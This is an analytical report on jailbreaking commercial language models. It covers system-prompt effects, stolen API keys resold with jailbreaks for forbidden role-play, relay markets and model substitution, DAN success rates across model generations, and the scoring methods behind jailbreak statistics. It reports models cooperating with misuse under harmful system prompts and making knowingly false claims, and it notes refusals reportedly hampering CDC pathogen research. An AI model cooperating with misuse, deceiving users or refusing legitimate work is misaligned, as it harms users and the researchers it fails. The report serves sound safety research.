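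Some safety rules also apply across a whole conversation. Anthropic publishes its consumer prompts, and in one it tells Claude to treat all later requests with extreme caution once it has refused one for child safety reasons. It also tells Claude not to explain coded terms used to trade child abuse material, even while refusing. Such rules could help when each message looks harmless by itself.

The results without a system prompt show that recent Claude models refuse plainly dangerous requests mostly because of their training. Grok 4 was different because xAI had put much of its refusal policy in the system prompt. Testers therefore have to measure the effect of removing the prompt separately for each model.

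### When the caller writes the prompt

On the API, a user can put a jailbreak in the system prompt, which usually carries more weight than a user's message. xAI did not test such jailbreaks on Grok 4's web app because users could not supply their own system prompts there.

xAI's standard jailbreaks rarely worked from that position, but another test of Grok 4.20 gave a less reassuring result. An automated auditing tool put the model in detailed scenarios where it could act as an agent, taking a series of actions instead of only answering questions. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 18% of these scenarios, and in 32% when the system prompt encouraged it. The corresponding rates for Grok 4 were both 16%, while Grok 4.1's fell from 24% to 20%. xAI describes the new weakness as a side effect of making the model better at following system prompts.

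The scenarios deliberately put pressure on the model, so these percentages do not measure how often it cooperates with misuse under ordinary conditions. They do show that a model can resist a set of known jailbreak texts and still give too much weight to a harmful system prompt.

Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts than Sonnet 4.6, even though its resistance to misuse improved overall. It also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 more often followed system prompts asking it to make claims it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. A test with no system prompt cannot detect either weakness.

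### Comparing an app with the API

The same jailbreak may give different results in an app and an API frontend for reasons other than the app's system prompt. One may run an older snapshot of the model, or the API may insert a hidden prompt. The frontend may also use a different reasoning setting, and the app may apply filters that the API lacks or add material from earlier chats.

Even a provider's own tests can give different results through the API and the web app. On a test of practical virology knowledge, Grok 4 answered 60% of questions correctly through the API and 71% through the web app. xAI had removed the safeguards for this test, so refusals are an unlikely explanation. In the model card, xAI does not explain the difference. The web app may have used other tools or settings, which could also affect a comparison of refusals.

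Chance alone can make the app and the API seem to differ. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on 30% of attempts in both. Someone who tries it three times in the app has a 34% chance of seeing only refusals, while someone who tries it ten times through the API has a 97% chance of at least one success. If they compared results, they could easily conclude that the app was safe and the API was not.

A dispute over Grok's image generator shows the same difficulty. In July 2026, the security firm Mindgard demonstrated a jailbreak that produced violent and sexual images. When reporters tried the prompt for Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts can be true, but neither gives a success rate. The security company Penligent recommends that jailbreak reports include the exact model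 version, interface, system prompt and number of attempts, among other details.

A fairer test would use the API to send the same requests to one model version with and without the app's published system prompt, keeping the settings and number of attempts the same. Outsiders can run this test on Claude and Grok because Anthropic and xAI publish their consumer prompts. They would still have to test the app separately to measure the effects of any filters, tools or memory that the API does not provide.

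## Stolen and resold access to commercial models

When someone misuses a stolen API key, the provider's penalties fall on the key's owner. The model is still trained to refuse, so getting forbidden content usually requires a jailbreak as well. In 2024 a security company recorded attackers using stolen keys and jailbreaks together.

### Permiso's decoy key

Many companies reach AI models through a cloud provider. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to Anthropic's Claude and other models through its Bedrock service. A customer's programs identify themselves with an access key, which programmers sometimes publish by accident when they share code on GitHub. Thieves had long used such keys for spam and mining cryptocurrency. According to Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked*, they turned to Bedrock in 2024 and mostly used Anthropic's models.

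Permiso, a cloud security firm, first saw this at a client in February 2024. None of the affected clients could tell what the thieves were asking for, because AWS records prompts and replies only if the customer turns logging on. So Permiso set up its own account with logging enabled and put a key to it on GitHub on June 25. Within minutes, strangers were trying the key. Over the next six weeks Permiso saw attempts from 12 networks, and on August 5 one attacker's traffic suddenly grew to thousands of requests.

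In two days Permiso recorded more than 75,000 successful requests, almost all of them for sexual role-play. The attacker was evidently running a chat service for other people and using common jailbreaks to bypass the models' content restrictions. Ian Ahl, who leads Permiso's threat research, told the news site Krebs on Security (2024) that much of the role-play was harmless. Some of it depicted rape and the sexual abuse of children. Permiso calls the share involving children small but gives no figure.

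The two days cost Permiso about $3,500, or less than five cents a request. Ahl explained that subscribers pay the operator of the chat service, who avoids paying for the model by charging it to someone else's account. Sysdig, another security firm, had estimated in June 2024 that this kind of theft could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day in the worst case, about 26 times the daily bill for the decoy.

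The recorded traffic may not be typical. Permiso found that the most popular program for sharing stolen keys does not, by default, use a key if logging is on. The attacker who used the decoy either had different software or had changed that setting, and so was less careful than many. More careful operators may host the same kind of role-play or something worse, but a decoy with logging enabled will rarely catch them.

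### Who noticed, and when

AWS told Krebs on Security that its services had worked as designed. It said the researchers had ignored basic security practice by publishing a key and had then chosen not to act on its warnings. Permiso's timeline partly supports this, since AWS noticed the exposed key on the first day and emailed suggestions for dealing with it. Most customers would presumably have shut the key off.

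On August 1, AWS automatically placed the key under restrictions meant for exposed credentials, but those restrictions did not cover Bedrock at the time. AWS blocked the misuse on August 6, about 35 hours after the surge began and 42 days after someone first misused the key. It added Bedrock to the restrictions only in the autumn, around the time Krebs on Security was preparing its story.

Nearly all of the 75,000 requests came from a single internet address in Moldova. AWS could see one customer account and one server, but not the people chatting through it. Even Permiso, which could read the conversations, could not identify these users. AWS asked customers to submit a form with their organization's name and a reason before using some models, but the attackers filled it in themselves or relied on one the victim had already submitted.

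Blocking the stolen key ended the service's free access through that key but didn't affect its subscribers, because the operator could move them to another one. Fixing the model to resist the jailbreaks can affect subscribers whichever stolen key the service uses. Permiso gave Anthropic the full logs on August 15, and Anthropic later confirmed that it knew about the jailbreaks and was working to stop them.

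### Chub and the word "uncensored"

Permiso suspected a link to Chub, the site where people share character cards, because almost every character name it looked up from the logs also appeared there. It called this evidence circumstantial. The evidence is weak because anyone can take a public card from Chub and use it in another program, so a matching name may indicate where a character came from but doesn't identify who was running the chat service.

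Chub told Krebs on Security that it only hosted the characters and that its own language models ran on its own infrastructure. It said that anyone taking part in such attacks could have used one of many interfaces that accept a user's key. It denied participating in or condoning anything illegal. Shortly before the story appeared, Chub removed a category called "Not Safe for Life", which included about 3,000 characters according to its own statistics page.

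At the time, Chub asked visitors in a home page banner whether OpenAI had banned them and offered "uncensored alternatives" from $5 a month. An "uncensored" service might run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Chub says it does, or it might pass messages to a commercial model through a stolen account and rely on jailbreaks, as the service in Permiso's logs did. Subscribers can't tell which from the word "uncensored", and the two could look identical in a chat window.

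Anthropic can train Claude to resist the jailbreaks that a hijacked service depends on, and AWS can cut off the account. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once someone has downloaded the weights. A January 2024 Fortune story on this trade, cited by Krebs on Security, drew on interviews with 18 developers and founders. It concluded that OpenAI first spurred the market for uncensored AI and that Meta's release of Llama then accelerated it.

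### The theft from LessWrong

In a similar theft at around the same time, an attacker used an old AWS key belonging to LessWrong, an online forum, to generate millions of tokens from several Claude models through Bedrock. The forum's team did not know how the key had leaked. Most of the ways an attacker could have found it would also have exposed the site's database password, so the team replaced the relevant credentials. It had no specific reason to think anyone had looked at users' data.

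The database also held keys to other AI services, which would have been easy to find, but nobody appears to have used them. This suggests an automated campaign that collected AWS keys from many victims without looking closely at any one victim.

It is unclear what the attacker wanted from Claude, because the site had kept no prompts or replies. Its remaining logs showed requests that failed due to formatting errors and then succeeded after a delay, as if someone were still building the system. Neither the attacker's software nor the internet addresses the team checked matched the signs Permiso had published, so another group may have been responsible. Nothing in the logs links the theft to role-play.

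Tokens are cheap, but stealing them may still be worth the trouble for services that offer forbidden role-play, because they risk losing any account they pay for themselves. Jailbreaks that work may therefore increase the demand for stolen keys. Other buyers want a lower price, and some of the people Microsoft has sued over stolen access apparently made nothing that broke its rules.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

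Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses through a cloud product called the Azure OpenAI Service. On December 19, 2024, it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Law360 now lists the case as *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court let Microsoft seize a website that the company considered essential to the defendants' operation, and the court papers became public on January 10, 2025.

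Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and describes a division of labor. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users made images with them. Microsoft alleges that members collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to enter the customers' accounts, and resold the access with instructions for producing forbidden content. Microsoft says this led to thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

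After the seizure, members began blaming one another. Some posted personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers also received emails about the operation, and one claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft suspects that several of these emails came from members trying to shift the blame, so the number is only a rough indication of the trade's size.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), dated February 27, names four people, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois but kept the right to sue again.

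The complaint relies on several laws:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking.
- The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent technical measures that protect copyrighted works.
- The Lanham Act covers trademarks and false claims about where a product comes from.
- The federal racketeering law (RICO) covers patterns of crime by an organized group. The alleged crimes here are wire fraud and access device fraud, as Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) explains.
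- Virginia law provides claims for interfering with property and with contracts.

Most of these claims seem to depend more on the stolen credentials than on what the models produced. The complaint also covers three users, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, who allegedly accessed Microsoft's systems unlawfully but did not appear to make anything that violated its terms. A user who jailbroke the same service through their own paid account would break those terms, but a hacking claim would be harder to make.

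Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and other countries. Neither its announcement nor Law360's listing reports a judgment, so the allegations should be treated as unproven. The seizure stopped one website, but its effect on the trade is less clear. Microsoft takes the quarrels and angry posts as evidence of deterrence, though they show only that members were alarmed, not how many gave up.

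### Who buys from relays

Relays sell access on a much larger scale, mostly in China. Anthropic does not offer Claude there, and opening an account requires a foreign phone number and payment card. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused customers that are more than half owned by firms in unsupported regions. In April 2026, it began asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie.

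*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes how the relays, known in Chinese as "transfer stations", get around these barriers. The customer pays in yuan through an ordinary payment app, and the relay forwards each request from an overseas server through accounts it controls. The relays' customers include university professors, students, programmers, hobbyists, companies and resellers.

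Matt Lenhard investigated the same market in July 2026 and found, according to Willison (2026), that buyers want cheap tokens or a way around regional restrictions, and that some are collecting replies to train another model, a practice called distillation. Buyers don't need a jailbreak for any of these purposes. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a question posted on LessWrong, a Chinese user calls a relay a "lifeline" to the best models because Anthropic has been cracking down on people who connect through virtual private networks.

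The evidence about buyers' motives is informal. Lenhard relied mainly on one Chinese forum thread, and Qian on conversations and desk research. Anyone who wanted forbidden content also had reason to keep quiet about it. Still, forbidden content was probably not the main reason for buying, because regional blocks and high prices affect every programmer in China who wants to use Claude, while sexual role-play interests only some of them.

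The discounts are large. Qian gives a usual price of one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, or about 14 cents. Lenhard found a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, which is about $60. (His article converts this to $0.13 of usage for each dollar spent, which would make the package far more expensive than buying from Anthropic. The figure appears to be the price in yuan of one dollar of usage.)

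Relays get their access from free trials, unused quotas, subscriptions split among many customers, and sometimes stolen payment cards. Qian could not establish how much of this access is stolen. Some relays may also make money from their customers' data, since every prompt and reply passes through their servers. A log of a programmer's work with Claude would be valuable for training a competing model. Chinese developers say some operators sell such logs, but Qian could not verify that this happens systematically.

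The market operates openly. *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, skybrian's collection of excerpts from Lenhard's article, mentions price-comparison sites, affiliate programs and a directory that runs a daily lottery for API keys. The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracks receive a combined 3.6 million visits a month, though they probably have far fewer customers because one person can visit many times.

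The US government has focused on distillation. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. Anthropic had reported in February that one network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Qian argues that the White House and Anthropic both mistook a general market for something a few laboratories had built for themselves. Her evidence for the wider market is good, but it does not rule out distillation by the laboratories, which could buy access from the same relays that students use.

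### What the provider sees

When a request comes through a relay, Anthropic sees the relay's internet address and the account that sent the request. The relay may spread one customer's messages over many accounts and send many customers' messages through the same account. A customer whose messages get an account banned may therefore continue through another. Qian writes that the suppliers behind a relay can set up a replacement within hours.

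Looking for patterns across accounts can help. Anthropic's Clio, a system designed for this, once identified a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to produce search-engine spam. Qian expects it to have more trouble with someone who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and sends them through different accounts. This is plausible, but she gives no example of anyone doing it through a relay.

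She also warns that a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could hide behind a relay as easily as a programmer avoiding a regional block. The relay would not by itself make Claude answer, but it would conceal the terrorist's identity, so the provider could not warn, ban or report them after a refusal as it normally could.

Stricter identity checks can also expose people to fraud. According to Qian, suppliers recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person, and someone could later reuse their faces and documents. She cites an earlier black market in iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya, which sold for less than $30 each. Bans and checks still raise a relay's expenses, and so presumably discourage some buyers, but they have not closed the market.

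### Whether a relay delivers the model it sells

A relay's customers cannot easily check which model answered them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 relays, which they call shadow APIs, in the code behind 187 research papers. They bought access to eight models from three of these relays and compared the results with those from the official APIs.

The team fingerprinted each model by sending it selected questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations of model and relay, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Two of the relays answered GPT-5 requests with responses that resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The method was right 96% of the time on models whose identity the team knew, so errors are unlikely to explain most of the mismatches.

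Some mismatches don't look like attempts to save money. One relay answered requests for GPT-5 mini with what appeared to be the larger GPT-5, and two answered requests for Gemini 2.0 Flash with what looked like its successor. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint is evidence of which model answered, but not proof, and that it doesn't show what the operator intended.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three relays the team tested. Model substitution may not explain the gap, because the fingerprints identified the model at all three relays as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The relays may have changed its settings or cut its answers short, but the team could not establish the cause. Qian nevertheless presents the result as an example of model swapping, and describes the study as an audit of all 17 services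 rather than three.

The same problem affects jailbreak tests. The team tried four known attacks and had another model score how harmful the answers were. With an attack that disguises the wording of a request, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API but about 0.67 through the relays. The relays were not necessarily safer, because a version of the model that was less able to work out what the disguised request said would also give fewer harmful answers, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with Base64 in 2023.

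Relays also sometimes scored higher than the official models. With requests encoded in Base64, one relay's GPT-5 mini scored 0.04, compared with 0.02 for the official model, though both scores are close to zero.

A researcher who tests a jailbreak through a relay could therefore publish a success rate for the wrong model, or for the right one with unknown settings. Of 92 projects from two major AI conferences in 2024 that called language models through an API, 21 used at least one relay. Many of their authors may have had no official way to buy access. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper, so no one can check what those services had been running.

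## Old prompts tested on newer models

DAN-style prompts mostly fail on recent models. When researchers reran them on newer OpenAI and Anthropic models, they almost never worked, although other jailbreaks still worked on the same models.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the widest comparison across model generations. The team tested 11 published jailbreak methods, including DAN, on 12 models from Meta and OpenAI. They wrote 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories such as hate, violence and self-harm, and combined every question with every method. A reply counted as a success only if it gave a complete answer to the original question. No model gave a complete answer when asked without a jailbreak, so every success in the table is due to the jailbreak. The table lists each company's models roughly from oldest to newest.

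| Model | DAN | Average of the 11 methods | Most successful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 5.0% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 6.5% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 7.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.7% | 4.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.3% | 24.7% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 13.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 14.2% | 53.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 4.7% | 13.3% |
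| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 5.9% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 6.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 5.3% | 38.3% |

DAN succeeded on eight of the 60 questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, one with the smallest Llama model, and none with the other ten models. Zero successes in 60 questions doesn't rule out a low success rate, because a prompt that worked 5% of the time would still fail all 60 in about one test out of twenty. The team also used only one DAN prompt per question. In 2023 the best prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection did far better than the average one, so a small selection could miss a prompt that still works.

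Huang and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed less often on newer models, especially within one family. The OpenAI results support this, as the average success rate fell from about 25% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 5% on GPT-5.2, despite a rise at GPT-4.1. However, the method that worked best against GPT-5.2 succeeded 38.3% of the time on that model, up from 28.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Llama results do not support the conclusion, because the average was already 5% on Llama 2 and barely changed in later models.

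The comparison leaves out Claude, Gemini and Grok altogether. Its newest OpenAI model is GPT-5.2, so it also misses the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families.

### Other tests of hand-written prompts

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts like those Shen and colleagues had collected. It used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with its own trained classifier for judging replies. The tests covered four OpenAI snapshots from 2023 and five distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

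| Model | Plain request | With a hand-written jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 22.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 33.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 9.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 34.4% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 32 billion parameters | 40.0% | 41.2% |

The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered a third of the requests when they were asked plainly and almost none when they were placed inside a jailbreak prompt. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern with different requests and a different judge, which makes it more likely that OpenAI's safeguard was reacting to the jailbreak text itself.

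The DeepSeek models answered about as many requests without the prompts as with them, which suggests that weaker refusal training made a jailbreak unnecessary. This is a simpler explanation than that of Wu and colleagues, who describe DeepSeek as more susceptible to prompts written by people.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides the best evidence for Anthropic's models. Franco tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, each in six fixed disguises, one of which was DAN-style role-play. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, a panel of judges confirmed 80 successes on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%).

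Franco does not report DAN separately, but even if every confirmed success had come from the DAN-style template, its success rate would have been about 1% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the panel reviewed only the replies that a faster scorer had flagged. He did not run the fixed templates on the newer Fable 5.1.

By contrast, *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports that DAN prompts succeeded in 31.8% of conversations in a red-teaming challenge, excluding one unusually easy task. This made DAN the most effective of the combined strategies. But participants in a challenge can adjust their wording as they go, and some of the tasks were to extract a secret word or a system prompt, which a model may give up far more readily than instructions for causing harm. The result is a good reason not to conclude that role-play no longer works, but it is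 weak evidence about whether someone can copy a prompt from 2023 and get dangerous help from a current commercial model.

### What counts as a success

Suppose a user asks how to pick a certain lock and tells the model to answer as DAN. In one reply, the model boasts, as DAN, that no rule applies and that any lock will open for someone bold enough, but it gives no instructions. In another, it begins "I'm sorry you're locked out" and then correctly explains the whole procedure. Each of these invented replies would count as a successful jailbreak under some researchers' scoring rules but not others.

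| Scoring rule | Boast in character | Apology, then full instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | Success: no listed phrase appears | Failure: "I'm sorry" is on the list |
| Complete answer | Failure: no instructions | Success |
| StrongREJECT score above 0.5 | Failure: 0.125 | Success: 1 |

A keyword rule searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any reply without them as a success. It takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it measures only whether the model used the usual words of refusal.

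StrongREJECT was an early attempt at something better. Souly and colleagues published it in 2024 under the title *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, and it is still in use. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out its formula. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the reply is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), then rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, each from 1 to 5:

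score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

A refusal always scores 0, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. DAN's boast scores 0.125 if the judge rates it 1 for specificity and 2 for convincingness.

Huang and colleagues instead test whether the reply answers the question as an unrestricted model would have. Their tool, also called JailMeter, first splits the reply into small units of meaning. One component selects the units that bear on the original question. Two others check the selection, one for relevance and one for padding, and send it back for revision until it stops improving. A last component receives only the selected text and assesses whether it answers the question completely. DAN's boast would leave it no text to assess.

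The filtering is there because jailbreaks add a lot of text unrelated to the request, such as a character's banter or program code, which seems to mislead automated judges. When the team removed both the relevance and padding checks, accuracy fell from 97.27% to 90.91%.

### How reliable JailMeter is

The 97.27% comes from a test on 330 replies by GPT-4o mini to jailbroken questions. The team had discarded every reply with an obvious refusal phrase, which are easy to score, and people labeled the rest. Three annotators checked a sample of 100 and agreed closely.

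The published scores imply that human labelers judged only 73 of the 330 replies to be complete answers. A keyword rule would have counted nearly all of them as successes. More than three quarters of the replies in this set that avoided refusal wording still failed to give the user what they had asked for.

A judge that called every reply a failure would have been 78% accurate. JailMeter made nine mistakes, missing four successes and counting five failures as successes. StrongREJECT, with GPT-4o mini as its judge, found only about a quarter of the successes. The method Shen and colleagues used in 2023, also run with GPT-4o mini, found none. In their own check, the method had agreed with people about 90% of the time, but the sample probably included many plain refusals.

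This comparison favors JailMeter, because people labeled the replies by the same complete-answer rule that JailMeter applies. StrongREJECT defines success somewhat differently, which lowers its score. JailMeter's accuracy also depends on the model behind it. It fell to 91% with GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o mini, and to 79% with a small open model. For the comparison of 12 models, the team used a cheaper version that was 95% accurate. Errors at that rate could change individual entries by a few points, but they are unlikely to hide a DAN prompt that regularly worked.

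### Why published rates disagree

Published success rates for the same attack on the same model can differ widely. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) cites a reported rate of 88.0% for the Past-Tense attack on GPT-4o, while Huang and colleagues measured 16.7%. They suspect that some attacks reword a request so heavily that the model answers a milder question, which a looser scoring rule counts as a success. The two figures also come from different sets of requests, so the scoring rule may explain only part of the gap.

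In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues isolated the effect of scoring more clearly. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests each, and scored the results using three procedures. One attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under a keyword rule, the highest rate of the eight, but in only four (2.7%), the lowest rate, when a language model scored the replies by StrongREJECT's criteria. The team read one model's 50 final replies to this attack and found that 31 merely repeated the request in English.

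The number of attempts affects the measured success rate, as it does when comparing an app with the API. If each independent attempt has a chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, or about 60% for 90 attempts at 1% each. A study that tries each request many times and counts any success will therefore report a much higher rate than one that tries each request once.

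Nguyen and colleagues showed this without using a jailbreak. They put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 in plain words, 100 times each. Every request succeeded at least once under the keyword rule, and half did under StrongREJECT's criteria. One of the researchers read the replies and informally judged the figure to be about 42%. In their main test, which asked each plain request once, none had succeeded under either rule. A jailbreak that needs 100 attempts should therefore be compared with 100 plain attempts.

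More detailed scoring can produce a higher number. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) reports 3,312 tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A yes-or-no rule gave a success rate of 22.6%, while a score that included partial credit for leaked information was 52.7%. JailMeter's rule ignores partial answers. That makes sense for deciding whether a prompt works as advertised, but it could understate the danger from someone who collects fragments over many conversations.

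Even judges that follow the same instructions disagree. Franco gave every flagged reply to five models from different companies and counted an attack as successful when at least four judged the reply harmful. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the flagged replies harmful, but Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. On the two attack families that he ran against all three Claude models, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 9.9% of the time if a single judge was enough, 8.2% under the four-judge rule, and 4.1% if all five had to agree. Opus 4.8 looked weakest of the three when one judge was enough, but Fable 5.1 did under the four-judge rule.

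Franco also found real cases like the apology in the lock example. About a fifth of the confirmed successes he sampled opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, then supplied the forbidden material. A judge that read only the first lines would have marked them as safe.

### Whether a jailbreak makes the answer worse

A complete answer can still be wrong, and JailMeter does not check facts. Some researchers have argued that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, a loss that Nikolić and colleagues named in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). According to Huang and colleagues, the team made models refuse questions in fields where answers are easy to check, such as biology and mathematics, and then checked whether jailbroken models answered them correctly. This avoids judging whether instructions for a real crime would work, but Huang and colleagues object that such questions may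 not resemble what criminals ask.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by researchers at Anthropic, found that jailbreaks reduce performance less in more capable models. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them multiple-choice questions from five scientific tests, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, so a model that usually answered 60% of questions correctly would fall to about 40%. Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

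The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they tested different models. The Anthropic team notes that earlier work had not covered the most capable models, and it found a substantial loss for Haiku 4.5. Most of the 28 jailbreaks encode the request, so the model has to decode it before answering. Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not, and across three models, success at decoding correlated closely with correct answers.

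Jailbreaks that don't use a code, including those based on role-play, reduce performance much less. From Claude Sonnet 4 onward, the typical loss was below 10%. So if a DAN-style prompt got past a capable model's refusals, the answer would probably be nearly as good as usual. The nonsense that DAN produced in 2023 may have had more to do with that model's limits and with instructions in the prompts to make things up.

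The Anthropic figures may understate the loss in practice. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score. A skilled attacker might do the same, but a casual user would do worse. Multiple-choice questions can also be guessed correctly, and they do not test whether a model can write out a long procedure without errors. Losses were larger on tests that required more reasoning, and Opus 4.6 showed an average loss of 40% in a preliminary experiment with a multi-step task. Still, Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate how well its models perform for attackers, and the researchers advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making answers worse.

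### New jailbreaks on current models

Current models that resist old prompts can still be jailbroken in other ways. Franco also used automated attacks, in which another language model writes the prompts. The strongest succeeded with 8.5% of requests on Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1. The fixed templates had far lower success rates of 0.17% and 0.04%, although each template gets only one prompt and an automated attempt can involve several.

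Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, had the highest attack success rate, but Franco used a newer attacking model against it, which may explain part of the difference. Much of Fable 5's good result comes from its giving no reply to 44% of the attempts in the two families of attack that he ran on all three models. Among attempts that got a reply, the strongest attack succeeded about 10% of the time on both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 12% on Fable 5.1. He tested the models through an API without the extra filters and monitoring that protect a finished product.

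Cisco, a networking and security company, found larger differences between providers. It tested 15 closed models in May 2026, first with single messages and then with conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Attack success rates rose from a few percent to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from a few percent to between 11% and 16% for the Claude models.

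Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest rate in conversations, 88%, with its reasoning mode off. Turning reasoning on roughly halved the rate. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate, about 8%, although it had done comparatively badly on single messages. A test that sends one prompt and records the reply, as most tests of DAN do, would have misranked these models' resistance to a persistent attacker. Role-play was one of the five kinds of strategy behind most outcomes in conversations, so the idea behind DAN is still in use even though the old prompts rarely work.

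In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco's researchers had also obtained potentially dangerous answers about biology. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* reports that the researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Journal that no model can be completely protected from a persistent enough user.

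The biology result is less precise than some headlines suggest. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) gives a top success rate of 88%. Grok had the same rate, the highest in Cisco's general test in May, which covered many kinds of request, so 88% is probably not a rate for biological questions. Getting past a safeguard within five turns shows that a method exists, but not how often it works or whether the answers would help someone build a weapon.

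The Journal's reporting offers some evidence that chatbots can give accurate answers to dangerous questions. Hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025, and experts who read some of the conversations judged parts of the information dangerously accurate, according to Digital Trends. OpenAI banned accounts involved in these exchanges. The article does not describe the exchanges as jailbreaks, so some users may have asked directly, without a jailbreak prompt.

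Stricter refusals could also hinder legitimate work. Digital Trends adds that Claude's restrictions reportedly hampered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working on a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak.

Also in July 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak. Establishing this would take results from a wide range of requests, including the failures, rather than a few screenshots of successes. Even if the claim is true, it concerns a new method and doesn't suggest that the old DAN prompts work again.

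## Filters that also cover the API

People keep finding new ways past refusal training, so some providers also run classifiers. Users cannot remove these by switching to another chat program or writing a new system prompt, but the provider has to turn them on for each interface to the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that interfaces without certain safeguards can introduce additional weaknesses.

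Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example. They block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### From written rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds the filter. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. (This is separate from *Claude's Constitution*, which guides the model's general behavior.) For chemical weapons, permitted content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while forbidden content includes purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production.

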